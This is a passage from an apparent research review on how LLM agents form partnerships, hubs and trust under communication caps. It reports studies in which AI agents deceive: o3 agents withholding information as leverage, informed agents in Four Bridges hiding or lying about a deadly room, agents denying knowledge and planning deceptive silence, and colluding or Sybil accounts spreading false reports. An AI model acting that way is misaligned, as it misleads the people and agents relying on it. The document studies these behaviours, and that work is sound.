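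Skyrms and Pemantle prove that the shares converge and that every possible division among the partners is equally likely. With nineteen peers, an agent eventually sends an average of 19 per cent of its messages to its favourite, 43 per cent to its top three, and 0.3 per cent to the peer it writes to least. The shares stay uneven, but agent 4 never completely stops writing to any peer.

Reinforcement can also be stronger than proportional. Suppose agent 4 chooses in proportion to the square of each weight. After ten replies from agent 7 and none from anyone else, it returns to agent 7 with probability 121/139, or 87 per cent, compared with 38 per cent under the proportional rule. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, sets out the general result that with any power above 1, the agent eventually chooses the same partner every time. This happens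 even though the agent starts by choosing at random, unlike the agent in the earlier lock-in calculation, which got stuck because it never explored.

A clear leader may take a long time to emerge. With two partners and a power of $p$, the chance that neither has a clear lead after $n$ choices shrinks only in proportion to $n^{1-p}$. If $p$ is 2, ten times as many choices make a close contest only ten times less likely. A partner with a clear lead after many choices will very probably keep it. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* shows that, under the proportional rule, neither of two partners ever takes every choice, though one eventually stays ahead for good.

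The cap matters in this model because it forces the agent to choose which peers to write to. An agent that could write to all nineteen peers every round would add 1 to every weight and have no favourites. An agent limited to two or three messages a round could still have favourites.

### How forgetting closes groups

Two agents form a pair when each favours the other, but agent 4 may favour agent 7 while agent 7 favours agent 12. Skyrms and Pemantle therefore also study a version in which each visit raises the weight that both agents give each other. Preferences then become mutual, but agents in a large group still divide their visits among many partners.

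If the agents also forget, each applying a forgetting factor below 1 to its weights every round, the population always ends up divided into closed groups, which are either pairs or stars. Members of a pair visit only each other. In a star, several agents visit only a central one, which divides its visits among them. Pairs were far more common than stars in simulations, and luck in the early rounds decided who paired with whom. If agents also choose at random very rarely, the stars break up, and twenty agents spend nearly all their time in ten pairs.

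Larger groups can form when agents meet in threes. In *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, Pemantle and Skyrms model agents that each pick two companions a round and forget a fixed share of their past. The population eventually splits into cliques of three, four or five agents who all keep choosing one another. The split happens much sooner when agents forget more each round. With six agents, all 1,000 simulations split into two cliques when agents forgot 50 per cent of the past each round, and 994 did at 40 per cent. At 30 per cent, only 13 had split after a million rounds, and at 20 per cent none had. Agents with long memories could therefore keep choosing companions from the whole group for as long as anyone would run them. A tight cap on memory might do more to create cliques than a tight cap on messages.

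Partners in these models are all equally good. In models where partners differ, reinforcement can sort agents by behavior. Skyrms and Pemantle use a stag hunt, in which two stag hunters who meet earn 1 each, a stag hunter who meets a rabbit hunter earns nothing, and a rabbit hunter always earns 0.75. If agents don't forget past rewards, they end up visiting only agents who hunt the same animal they do.

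This sorting can help cooperation spread. Skyrms and Pemantle let agents occasionally switch to whichever type had done better in the previous round. When agents had a 1 per cent chance of switching each round, they all ended up hunting stag in 71 per cent of simulations. At 10 per cent, they did so in only 22 per cent, because agents gave up on stag hunting before the stag hunters had found one another. As in the simulations by Santos and colleagues, cooperators did better when ties changed quickly relative to strategies.

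### Fifty LLM agents without a message cap

Alisch and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether LLM agents form such groups without being directed to. They gave fifty agents fixed personas but no task, and each agent wrote its own memory. The agents chose whether to communicate and with whom, and could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces. All ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Messages had no cap, although each model call could produce at most 4,096 tokens. The researchers did not use a formula to compute trust. They ran the simulation ten times from identical starting conditions.

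In all ten worlds, agents contacted many others at first and then narrowed their contacts. A pair that had recently begun to interact had a 57 per cent chance of falling silent in the next hour, and a silent pair had a 1.4 per cent chance of resuming. Alisch and colleagues call a pair sustained if it stays in contact for at least seven hours in a row. Each world had about 81 sustained pairs out of a possible 1,225, so each agent had 3.2 sustained partners on average. One of these partners accounted for 58 per cent of the agent's sustained contact.

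The contact network had a modularity of 0.43, which Alisch and colleagues describe as typical of human social networks. Agents returned 82 per cent of direct-message links. They had no tasks to help one another with, so they were answering messages rather than repaying favours. The study shows that agents can form pairs without a message cap.

The longer a pair had been in contact, the more likely it was to continue, with the probability levelling off near 90 per cent after seven hours. Habit could produce this pattern, as in the reinforcement model, but so could initial differences between pairs, if badly matched pairs stopped talking early. Across the ten repeated worlds, 23 pairs became sustained in four or more, compared with about 12 expected if agents had kept their usual number of partners but chosen them at random. So some agents were more likely to pair with each other from the start.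 Chance still played a large part, since 544 different pairs became sustained in at least one world.

### What predicted a lasting pair

Alisch and colleagues looked for signs in the first two hours of contact that a pair would last. They scored messages on 11 emotions and 241 traits, using patterns of activity inside two other language models. Pairs that expressed similar emotions unusually strongly lasted at 1.24 times the normal rate, and pairs that did the same with traits lasted at 1.30 times the normal rate. Differences in the agents' answers to personality questionnaires did not predict which pairs lasted, and similarity between their written personas made only a slight difference.

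The amount of talk was a better predictor of whether a pair lasted than the tone. The researchers trained statistical models on nine worlds and tested them on the tenth, measuring how often a model ranked a pair that lasted above one that did not. Guessing would score 50 per cent, persona similarity scored 55 per cent and first-contact expression scored 65 per cent. A model that used how much the two agents said to each other at first contact, how evenly they shared the talking and how active each had been beforehand scored 75 per cent. Adding expression barely improved it.

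A further test, of a single case, suggests that partnerships depended on what agents remembered, so an agent that loses its memory of a partner may also lose the partner. Two agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, exchanged memories and conversation histories but kept their personas. In a comparison run without the exchange, Leonard's regular partner Mary sent him 574 messages over the next day. After the exchange, she sent him none and began writing to Jacquelynn, who now had his memories.

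### Differences between models

Other models behaved very differently in the same world. The table shows how many of the 49 possible partners an agent kept, and how much of its sustained contact went to its favourite. The Qwen and Llama figures are averages over ten worlds, and the other two models' figures come from one world each.

| Model | Sustained partners per agent | Contact with favourite |
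|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.6 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 3.2 | 58% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39 | 5% |

Contact includes reading someone's post, so a Gemini agent with 39 partners was not necessarily holding 39 conversations. Qwen agents had broader networks, with 13 partners each, when they had personas based on real people's survey answers. Restricting the original agents to the public feed also broadened their networks, which suggests that private messages help pairs separate from the rest of the group.

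Contacts therefore narrowed in two of the four models, and the findings about who pairs with whom are even less general. No pair became sustained in four or more of the ten Llama worlds, although an effect as large as Qwen's would have produced about four such pairs. Expression at first contact also made no difference for Llama, but it helped predict pairs in the single GLM world and, less consistently, with two other sets of personas.

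A message cap would probably change the broad networks most, because an agent that can send one message an hour cannot write to 39 partners every hour. Alisch and colleagues did not test this. They expect agents to keep more partners when a shared task requires coordination, so a group with such a task might not narrow its contacts as much as this one did.

### From pairs to larger groups

Pairs can grow into larger groups through triadic closure, the tendency of two agents with a common partner to become partners themselves. If agents 4 and 7 both deal with agent 12, closure means that they start dealing with each other too. The three then form a triangle, the smallest strict clique larger than a pair.

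In *Experimental evidence on the emergent social network patterns of LLM-driven multi-agent system*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this tendency among 64 agents running on DeepSeek-R1. Each agent planned one action a round for 150 rounds and chose whom to involve. After an interaction, the language model adjusted the strength of the relationship by up to three points either way, on a scale from −100 to 100. Across nine runs, agents with common partners formed new ties more often than in random networks where every agent had the same number of links. They also returned ties more often, and tightly connected subgroups developed.

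Some of this structure came from the design. Agents started with a mixture of preset and random relationships, and each had a team label in its profile. Two agents with a common partner were more likely to connect if they had the same label. Larger teams had weaker internal ties on average, as expected if each agent divides a limited number of actions among its teammates. The limit of one planned action a round resembles the cap in the running example, but Chen and colleagues did not vary it, so the experiment cannot show whether it contributed to the subgroups. Subgroups could isolate their members from evidence held elsewhere, and divided observation networks can harm the wider group.

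How agents meet may determine how strongly they prefer similar partners. Alisch and colleagues report that in earlier studies, LLM agents strongly preferred similar partners when they chose from a list describing each candidate. Their own agents met through conversation, and they did not favour others from the same region and only weakly favoured those with similar personalities. An agent choosing from a list has little besides the listed attributes to base its choice on.

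### Group labels under a cap on cooperation

Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, tested a communication cap. Twenty agents belonged to two groups of ten with meaningless names, Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, the program gave one agent a randomly chosen target, and the agent could compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. A formula updated trust scores, which started at 0.5 and appeared in the agents' prompts. For example, a compliment raised trust by 0.15, and cooperation raised it by 0.20.

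Lee compared hidden labels, visible labels, and visible labels with a cap. Under the cap, an agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns, and the program changed any further attempt to a neutral act. Each agent acted about 25 times in all, so it had five or six cooperative acts or alliance offers to divide among 19 peers. It saw its remaining allowance on every turn.

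The table shows the average trust in an agent's own group minus its trust in the other group, over 20 runs per condition. The last two columns give assortativity by label in a network that links two agents if their mutual trust averages at least 0.6.

| Model | Bias, labels hidden | Bias, labels visible | Bias, visible with cap | Assortativity, visible | Assortativity, visible with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
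| Qwen3 8B | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.093 | 0.071 |
| Falcon 3 10B | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 | −0.012 | −0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 | −0.021 | −0.044 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 | −0.006 | −0.008 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 | −0.042 | −0.044 |

All six models favoured their own group once they could see the labels. They did so mainly by being friendly to their own group and neutral to the other, rather than by criticising outsiders. Qwen3 agents were neutral towards the other group about 30 percentage points more often than towards their own. An observer who counted each type of act without checking who received it would have missed the bias.

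The cap lowered average bias in all six models, and the falls for Qwen3, Llama and Mistral were at least three times their standard errors. This is probably because the cap replaced some favours to an agent's own group with neutral acts. OLMo, for example, cooperated on 68 per cent of turns without the cap but could cooperate on only about 20 per cent with it.

That explanation does not fit Llama, which used compliments 85 per cent of the time. Compliments had no cap, so the limit can seldom have restricted it, yet its bias fell by almost three-quarters. Perhaps the allowance displayed in the prompt changed its behaviour. Showing the allowance without enforcing it would test this.

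Random links would give an assortativity of −0.053 (−1/19), because an agent can't link to itself and so only 9 of its 19 possible partners share its label. Compared with this baseline, visible labels produced clear clustering in Qwen3 and Falcon and much less in the other four models. The cap increased clustering only in Falcon, from 0.083 to 0.105.

These clusters exist only in the trust scores, because the program assigned the partners. If agents could choose their own partners, one that slightly preferred its own group could use its few queries on that group and learn nothing about anyone else. A cap might then deepen the division that it reduced here. Lee's models are also small, and larger ones may respond differently to both labels and caps.

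### When popularity attracts more contacts

A hub is an agent with far more links than most others. Private habits do not produce hubs. In the proportional reinforcement model, different agents favour different peers, and in the long run an agent receives an average of one message a round, with a standard deviation of only about 0.22.

Hubs form only if agents who have never dealt with a popular agent are also drawn to it, directly or through a shared reputation. Network scientists call this preferential attachment. Alisch and colleagues report that Papachristou and Yuan (2025) found it when LLM agents chose partners from a list.

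A cap on how many messages each agent can answer could prevent hubs, although a cap on how many queries it can send does not. Suppose each agent can answer one message a round and, as in the illustration, a sender gives more weight to another agent only when that agent replies. If an agent receives five messages, each has a 20 per cent chance of being answered, while a single message is always answered. Senders are therefore more likely to get replies from less popular agents, and they gradually spread out. This depends on senders giving up on a busy agent, and its strong public reputation might keep them trying.

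### The glass-ceiling experiments

If hubs form, the group benefits most when its best-informed agents occupy them. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) studied whether this happens in networks of 100 agents that answer questions or debate. They use "glass ceiling" for cases where weaker or equal agents become prominent at the expense of others.

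The agents could only partly choose their partners. Software proposed each contact, favouring whichever type of agent already accounted for more of the communication. The receiving agent then judged the sender's message and decided how much communication to allow, up to 100 tokens and three extra rounds. Every step of network growth added the same total communication. Preferential attachment was therefore partly built in, so the experiments are more informative about which agents benefited from it than about whether it arises on its own.

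Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure a type's influence as its outgoing communication divided by its incoming communication. Stronger models usually became more influential. GPT-4.1 agents gained more influence than GPT-4.1 mini agents, and larger or newer Gemini and Llama models had a similar advantage over weaker ones.

Roles could reverse this order. When all agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, those prompted to explain answers became more influential than those prompted to verify them, and proponents in a debate became more influential than opponents. These advantages generally persisted even when the explainers and proponents ran on a weaker model. Some of the difference may reflect the jobs themselves, since explaining involves sending more information than checking. Other agents have therefore not necessarily misjudged a verifier that sends little.

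The roles still affected the answers. Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze the networks and let the agents communicate for five more rounds. Correct answers spread when the prominent agents were reliable, and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) spread when they were not. Reducing communication from explainers to verifiers modestly improved accuracy when the explainers were less reliable, but lowered it when prominence matched reliability. A designer would therefore need to know which agents are reliable before deciding whether to limit a hub.

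In the illustration, early luck determines which partner becomes the favourite, but Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that, under certain conditions, the division of communication between two types of agent always settles at the same value. If those conditions hold, an advantage that comes from an agent's role or model will reappear whenever the group restarts and its network forms again.

### Hubs on Moltbook

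Hubs have also appeared outside experiments, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In AIhub's *Emergence of fragility in LLM-based social networks* (2026), Francesco Bertolotti describes an analysis of about 235,000 posts and more than 1.5 million comments by nearly 40,000 users. The researchers linked two agents whenever one commented on the other's post. They did not control the agents' models, limits or choice of partners, and did not measure trust.

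A few agents received a very large share of the comments, and a minority wrote most of the posts and comments. Almost all agents belonged to one connected network when the researchers ignored the direction of the comments, but a much smaller core remained when they required a path of comments in both directions between any two agents. Many agents on the edge of the network commented on others without receiving attention in return, or received comments without responding.

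When the researchers then removed agents at random from their map of the network, it stayed largely connected. It broke up quickly when they removed the most connected agents, especially those that commented on many others. The remaining agents could not form new links in this test. On a live platform they could look for other partners, though a tight cap on messages would slow them down.

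## Defection and withheld information

When a busy hub doesn't reply to a query, it may be saving effort for its own benefit, wrongly believe that the asker never returns favours, not know how to answer, or have used up its answers for the round. Only the first of these is defection, but the asker gets nothing in every case and may conclude that the hub has defected.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

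Over many observations, the four causes leave different patterns:

| Why agent 7 does not help | What many observations would show |
|---|---|
| Private gain | It refuses even when it has answers left, but helps if someone pays it or can punish it |
| Misjudging the partner | It refuses the agents it distrusts and helps the rest |
| Lack of skill | It sends poor answers or none, whoever asks |
| Cap already spent | It fails to reply only in rounds when several agents ask |

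Agent 4 gets one query a round, so it sees almost none of this. It doesn't know how many other agents queried agent 7 in the same round or what they received. It could ask them, but each question takes up a round.

A cap on answers can leave many queries unanswered even when every agent is willing and able to help. Suppose each of twenty such agents queries one random peer per round and can answer one query per round. The chance that nobody queries a particular agent is $(18/19)^{19}\approx 0.36$, so on average about 13 agents receive at least one query and answer one, and the other 7 queries go unanswered.

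One missed reply is therefore weak evidence of defection. If agent 4 starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that agent 7 never helps anyone, a missed reply should raise that suspicion to 41 per cent. If agent 4 doesn't know about the cap and expects willing agents to reply nine times in ten, its suspicion rises to 71 per cent. If it knew that five agents had queried agent 7 that round, its suspicion would rise to only 24 per cent.

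### How one missed reply starts a feud

Suppose agents 4 and 7 query each other every round and play tit-for-tat. After three rounds of mutual help, the beta rule gives each a trust of 0.80 in the other. In round 4, agent 12 also queries agent 7. Agent 7 answers agent 12 and has no answer left for agent 4.

| Round | Agent 4 helps agent 7 | Agent 7 helps agent 4 | Agent 4's trust in agent 7 | Agent 7's trust in agent 4 |
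|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | yes | no (cap spent) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 5 | no (copies round 4) | yes | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 6 | yes | no (copies round 5) | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The two now take turns refusing each other, and the partnership produces half of what it did before. Each agent's trust in the other drifts towards 0.50. If agent 7 is busy again in round 5, when it would otherwise have helped, neither agent helps the other from then on, even though neither ever tried to gain at the other's expense.

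Agent 4 could avoid the feud by waiting for several missed replies in a row. With random queries, a willing agent misses two in a row 13 per cent of the time and three in a row 5 per cent of the time. A popular agent will have such runs more often, since it tends to be busy in every round. Waiting also gives real defectors more help that they don't return. The program could instead publish which agents have used up their allowance, which a defector could not fake, unlike a "busy" message.

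Models differ in how readily they retaliate. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that small instruction-tuned models were often reluctant to punish defection, while small reasoning models gave too much weight to immediate payoffs.

### When help is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes both the cap on communication and the private gain from refusing to share information. Ten agents play for 20 rounds and hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each, and a public directory lists who holds what. An agent can request pieces, send copies of its own and submit finished tasks on its turn, all without limit or charge.

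Sending a piece does not change the sender's earnings, and every agent is instructed to maximise the group's revenue. The language model decides whom each agent asks and answers, without using a trust formula. All ten agents in a group run on the same model.

A simple program completes 204 tasks by always asking, answering and submitting as soon as it can. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent of that number, while groups of the weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent. General capability did not predict performance across the eight models tested, though eight is too few to rule out a connection.

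Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. In one version, software makes all the requests, and the model still decides whether to answer them. In the other, software answers every request truthfully, so the model only has to ask for the right pieces of information and submit its tasks. The table gives output as a percentage of the 204 tasks. Its last two columns show how two remedies, step-by-step instructions and a bonus for sending information, affected output in the ordinary game.

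| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated | With instructions | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
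| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered well but asked poorly. The first three models, by contrast, did well when software answered for them, so they evidently could ask and submit, but they stayed below 20 per cent when software did the asking. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information.

About 39 per cent of o3's private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One o3 agent called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output. The o3 agents seem to have misjudged the situation, since refusing to share earned them nothing. But each played with nine other o3 agents, so any that expected the others to bargain were probably right.

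The case against o3-mini is weaker. In the ordinary game, it answered 95 per cent of requests, and only 0.1 per cent of its notes contained such language. Its output fell by two-thirds when software made the requests instead, even though this should have made its job easier. The software asks every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have had more requests than they could handle. They also became worse at submitting tasks for which they already had all the pieces, which looks more like overload than unwillingness.

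Yadav and colleagues recommend instructions for models that lack skill and bonuses for models that withhold information, but GPT-5-mini, which they class as withholding, gained more from the instructions. A third remedy hid public notices, other agents' earnings and the agent's own past notes. It more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, though only from 12 tasks to 25, and Claude Sonnet 4 did somewhat worse.

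In groups of twenty, output as a share of the best possible changed little for o3 and o3-mini but fell from 65 to 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Testing the same game with a cap

Yadav and colleagues left out bandwidth limits, communication costs and competing incentives, and therefore expect cooperation to fail more often in practice. Adding a cap to the same game would test the effect of limited bandwidth, but comparing raw output would be misleading because the cap also lowers the number of tasks that perfectly cooperative agents could complete. If each agent could send only one piece a round, the group could make at most 200 transfers. An agent starts with about a tenth of the pieces, so a new task needs 3.6 more on average. Even with perfect cooperation, the group would therefore complete only roughly 60 tasks. The 34 tasks that o3 completed without a cap would be more than half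 of that.

A fair test would recalculate the best possible output under each cap and measure the models against it. It would also automate requests and answers as before, to distinguish shortfalls caused by unwillingness, lack of skill or the cap itself. A cap might not worsen every result, since limiting requests could help o3-mini if too many had overwhelmed it.

The test should also compare separate allowances for requests and answers with a single shared allowance. Under a shared allowance, an agent that answers a request can make one fewer request of its own, which turns the game into a social dilemma.

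### Announced and silent restrictions

A cap may also change behaviour because agents know about it. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, studied this in a stag hunt with four players. Each player earns 10 if all four choose stag. Otherwise, those who chose hare earn 3 and those who chose stag earn nothing. Before choosing, each agent broadcasts one non-binding word, which game theorists call cheap talk. The main group was Mixtral, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. They played five rounds per game, could not choose or exclude partners, and judged one another without a formula.

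In some games, a programmed agent always said "stag" and chose hare, which made group success impossible. The other agents' cooperation fell from 98 per cent in the first round to 43 per cent in the second. Qwen and Llama mostly kept trying to cooperate, and models that persisted like this averaged 0.45 points a round. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped cooperating permanently after the first betrayal, and models that did this averaged 2.42.

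Other games had no programmed defector but limited whose words each agent could see. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In a star, a central agent saw every agent's word, and the others saw only the central agent's. The prompt either mentioned the restriction or omitted it. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which all four agents chose stag, over 20 games per condition.

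| Whose words an agent sees | Restriction announced | Restriction silent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70 | 100 |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5 | 100 |
| Only the central agent's (star) | 0 | 80 |

Hiding messages did little damage as long as agents didn't know about it. El Mir and colleagues suggest that agents who learn of hidden messages begin to worry about what the unseen players intend.

However, the two sets of prompts differed in other ways. The announced version included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The silent version left out the number of players and hid the past actions of unseen players as well as their words. In the first row of the table, success differed by 30 points even though no one's words were hidden, which shows that such details matter.

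Telling agents the number of players may be especially important. The ordinary game, which gives the number and says nothing about visibility, had a success rate of 77 per cent. The silent version in which everyone sees everything had a success rate of 100 per cent, and it appears to differ only in omitting the number. In the silent ring, an agent saw two other players' words and had no sign that a fourth player existed, so it may have thought it had heard from everyone. The experiment therefore compares agents that knew they were missing information with agents that probably believed they were not. Agents that know they belong to a group of twenty could not easily believe this.

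### How far one unanimity game can carry this

Stag is worth choosing only if the chance that all three others choose it exceeds 30 per cent. An agent in the ring that fully trusts its two neighbours therefore needs to be only just over 30 per cent confident that the fourth player will choose stag. But each neighbour also has a player whose messages it cannot read, and may choose hare because of that. Telling everyone about the restriction can therefore lower an agent's confidence even in players whose messages it has read.

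The problem grows with group size. In a stag hunt with twenty players, an agent that has heard from one reliable player must count on the other eighteen. If they choose independently, each must be at least 94 per cent likely to choose stag.

Most exchanges in the running example don't require unanimous cooperation. When agent 4 decides whether to help agent 7, the benefit depends on agent 7 and perhaps a few future helpers. An announced cap should do less harm there, though El Mir and colleagues did not test this. They acknowledge that the unanimity rule makes cooperation unusually fragile. A cleaner experiment would change only the sentence announcing the restriction, then repeat the game with a rule that requires only three of the four agents to hunt stag.

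The result also gives little reason to hide caps from agents. The hidden words did not matter much here because nearly every agent intended to cooperate. An undisclosed restriction that hid a warning would do more damage. Knowing that answers are capped can protect trust, because it gives agent 4 an innocent explanation for a missed reply.

### Telling agents that someone knows more

In a different game, announcing a gap in information made agents more honest. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) had four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, worth 2 points to an agent alone in a room and less to agents that share one. An agent that enters the fourth, a "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room that is, and its instructions call this secret.

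Eight recent models took turns in the informed role, each for 49 games. Agents could write to anyone and choose any room, and they judged one another without a formula. The program limited discussion to 35 seconds and cut long messages without telling the senders.

The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73 per cent of games, ranging from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Then the experimenters told everyone that one player knew the death room, without saying who. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90 per cent to zero in GPT-5.6 Sol, but stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The other agents also became more willing to believe warnings. When the informed agent was honest, at least one other agent entered the death room in 88 per cent of the original games, but in only one of 229 games after the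 announcement.

Casey and colleagues think that agents became more honest because others pressed them to say what they knew. The stag hunters couldn't do this, since they could broadcast only one word and could not ask an unseen player anything. So knowing about a gap may help agents that can ask about it and discourage those that can't. A tight cap on queries would put agents closer to the stag hunters' position.

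### Silence as a form of deception

Direct questions also lead some agents to lie when they could otherwise have misled others by staying silent. Before the announcement in Four Bridges, one game in 392 was classified as involving false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. Afterwards 42 were, and in 39 of them the informed agent denied having the information.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, studied this in a simulated settlement where agents gather resources. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 and had goals written as stories that did not mention deception or strategy. They could communicate freely or stay silent, and the study did not test a cap on messages. The agents' goals were aligned in some groups, competing in others, and mixed in the rest.

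Agents with aligned goals had the highest share of deceptive messages, at about 29 per cent, compared with 22 per cent in competitive groups and 19 per cent in mixed ones. Fabrication became two to seven times as common by the late rounds, as the settlement's resources ran down. But the share of deceptive messages doesn't reflect that competitive agents had largely stopped talking and were hoarding resources.

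In a made-up example, one agent sends 20 messages in 20 rounds, 6 of them deceptive. Another finds just as much information over the same period but sends only 5 messages, 1 of them deceptive. The first agent's deception rate is 30 per cent, whether measured by message or by round. The second agent's rate is 20 per cent by message and 5 per cent by round, so it looks more honest on both measures, especially by round, even though it shared less. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern, with a much larger difference between aligned and competitive groups per opportunity than per message.

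They also classified deception as planned or impulsive. About one in five deceptive rounds was planned in aligned groups, compared with four in five in competitive groups. Between 61 and 93 per cent of rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message, because the plan was to withhold information.

Other methods would have missed most of this. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares each agent's declared intention with its next action in a game where agents can attack one another. The two differed 44 per cent of the time even when the rules did not permit lying. That method misses agents that declare nothing, and it may count a change of mind as a lie. *When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, used repeated games in which every agent wrote a private plan and then made an announcement. In the most deceptive conditions, agents had already planned to break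 over 90 per cent of the announcements they broke. Agents could not stay silent, so planned deception had to appear as a false announcement. The games and models also differed from those in the settlement, so comparing the results does not isolate the effect of allowing silence.

Private plans are uncertain evidence of intention too. Shi (2026) notes in *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis on these experiments, that the model generates its written plan, which may not reflect how it reached its decision. Stated trust can also mislead. When Claude and GPT agents played a game about splitting a restaurant bill, their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5 while both kept ordering the expensive meal. They had stopped lying about their orders, so each trusted the other to defect as announced.

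Researchers disagree about whether silence is deception. Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it neither shares information that others need nor uses it to help them. Narrower definitions require a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes, or a deliberate and successful attempt to create a false belief. The choice of definition most affects how Grok 4.6 is judged, because it stayed silent or went along with a dangerous plan in 69 per cent of its original games. It matters less for Claude Opus 5, which proposed the death room to another agent in 90 per cent of its original games.

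A cap makes silence even harder to classify. An agent that knows five useful facts but can send only one must leave out four. The program may also cut short a message the agent meant to send in full. In Four Bridges, 13 of 392 classifications changed depending on whether the researchers used what the informed agent wrote or what the others received. To check whether the cap caused an omission, experimenters could give the same agent more messages. If it then reveals the missing fact, the cap was probably the cause. If it still omits the fact with messages to spare, it either chose to withhold it or did not realise that anyone needed it.

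## False reports and disposable identities

A silent agent only deprives others of evidence. An agent that lies about how others have behaved can steer the group away from a good partner or towards a bad one. A cap on communication affects each of the main methods differently:

- Colluders can praise one another. If each account can send one message a round, two colluders spread at most two false reports a round. But honest agents face the same limit, so the colluders' share of all reports may not fall.
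- A false accusation does the most harm to an agent with a short record, and a cap keeps records short. Under the beta rule, one invented bad answer lowers a stranger's trust from 0.50 to 0.33, but after ten good answers it lowers trust only from 0.92 to 0.85. The accused agent may never hear of the lie, and has to use its own messages to rebut it.
- One operator can run many accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Ten accounts can send ten messages a round, so a cap per account restricts an honest agent far more than it restricts this attacker.
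- An agent with a bad record can return under a new name. Under the beta rule, any agent with more bad outcomes than good ones gains by starting again. A cap slows down warnings, so the agent can use each name for longer.

### Three reports or nine

Suppose agent 9 usually gives bad answers, and agents 2 and 3 are its accomplices. Agent 4 has never dealt with agent 9 and counts each report as one observation. Agents 2 and 3 tell it that agent 9 gave a good answer, and agent 5 reports a bad one. Agent 4's trust in agent 9 is then (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.60, above the 0.50 it gives a stranger. Six more honest reports of bad answers would lower that trust to (2 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 0.27, but at one query a round, agent 4 would need six more rounds to collect them.

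A reader with a small allowance is safer asking random agents than reading volunteered reports. If agent 4 picks three witnesses at random from the eighteen available, it has only a 2 per cent chance of picking both accomplices. If it relies on the first three reports to arrive, the accomplices can write early and fill two of the three places every time, and a system that sells priority would let them buy those places. Most models in ALIGN coped with two coordinated liars, but agents there had a public log of every report.

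Reading more reports helps only if most accounts are honest. In a large group where a third of accounts lie, the majority of three random reports is false 26 per cent of the time, and the majority of nine is false 14 per cent of the time. If fake accounts raise the share of liars to 60 per cent, these figures rise to 65 and 73 per cent, so a reader who trusts the majority is more likely to be wrong after nine reports than after three.

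Weighting witnesses by past accuracy, as TRAVOS does, can reduce the influence of liars once they are known, but an agent limited to one query a round could need hundreds of rounds to identify them. Accomplices can also tell the truth about everyone except agent 9, so that they have good records as witnesses when they lie about it.

### EigenTrust and its starting peers

EigenTrust weights each opinion by the reputation of whoever holds it. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious users upload fake files. Each agent subtracts its bad experiences with a peer from its good ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides by its total, so that its trust in all its peers adds up to 1. If $c_{ji}$ is the share that agent $j$ gives agent $i$, the algorithm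 repeatedly updates agent $i$'s reputation $t_i$:

$$t_i \leftarrow (1-a)\sum_j c_{ji}t_j + a\,p_i.$$

The last term reserves a fraction $a$ of all reputation for a few starting peers that the designers already trust. Agent $i$'s share of that reserve is $p_i$, which is zero if agent $i$ is not a starting peer.

Without this reserve, a group of colluders could take everything. Suppose every honest agent gives 5 per cent of its trust to the colluders, who trust only one another. If no starting peer is a colluder, their combined share of reputation $m$ settles where

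$$m=(1-a)\left[m+0.05(1-m)\right].$$

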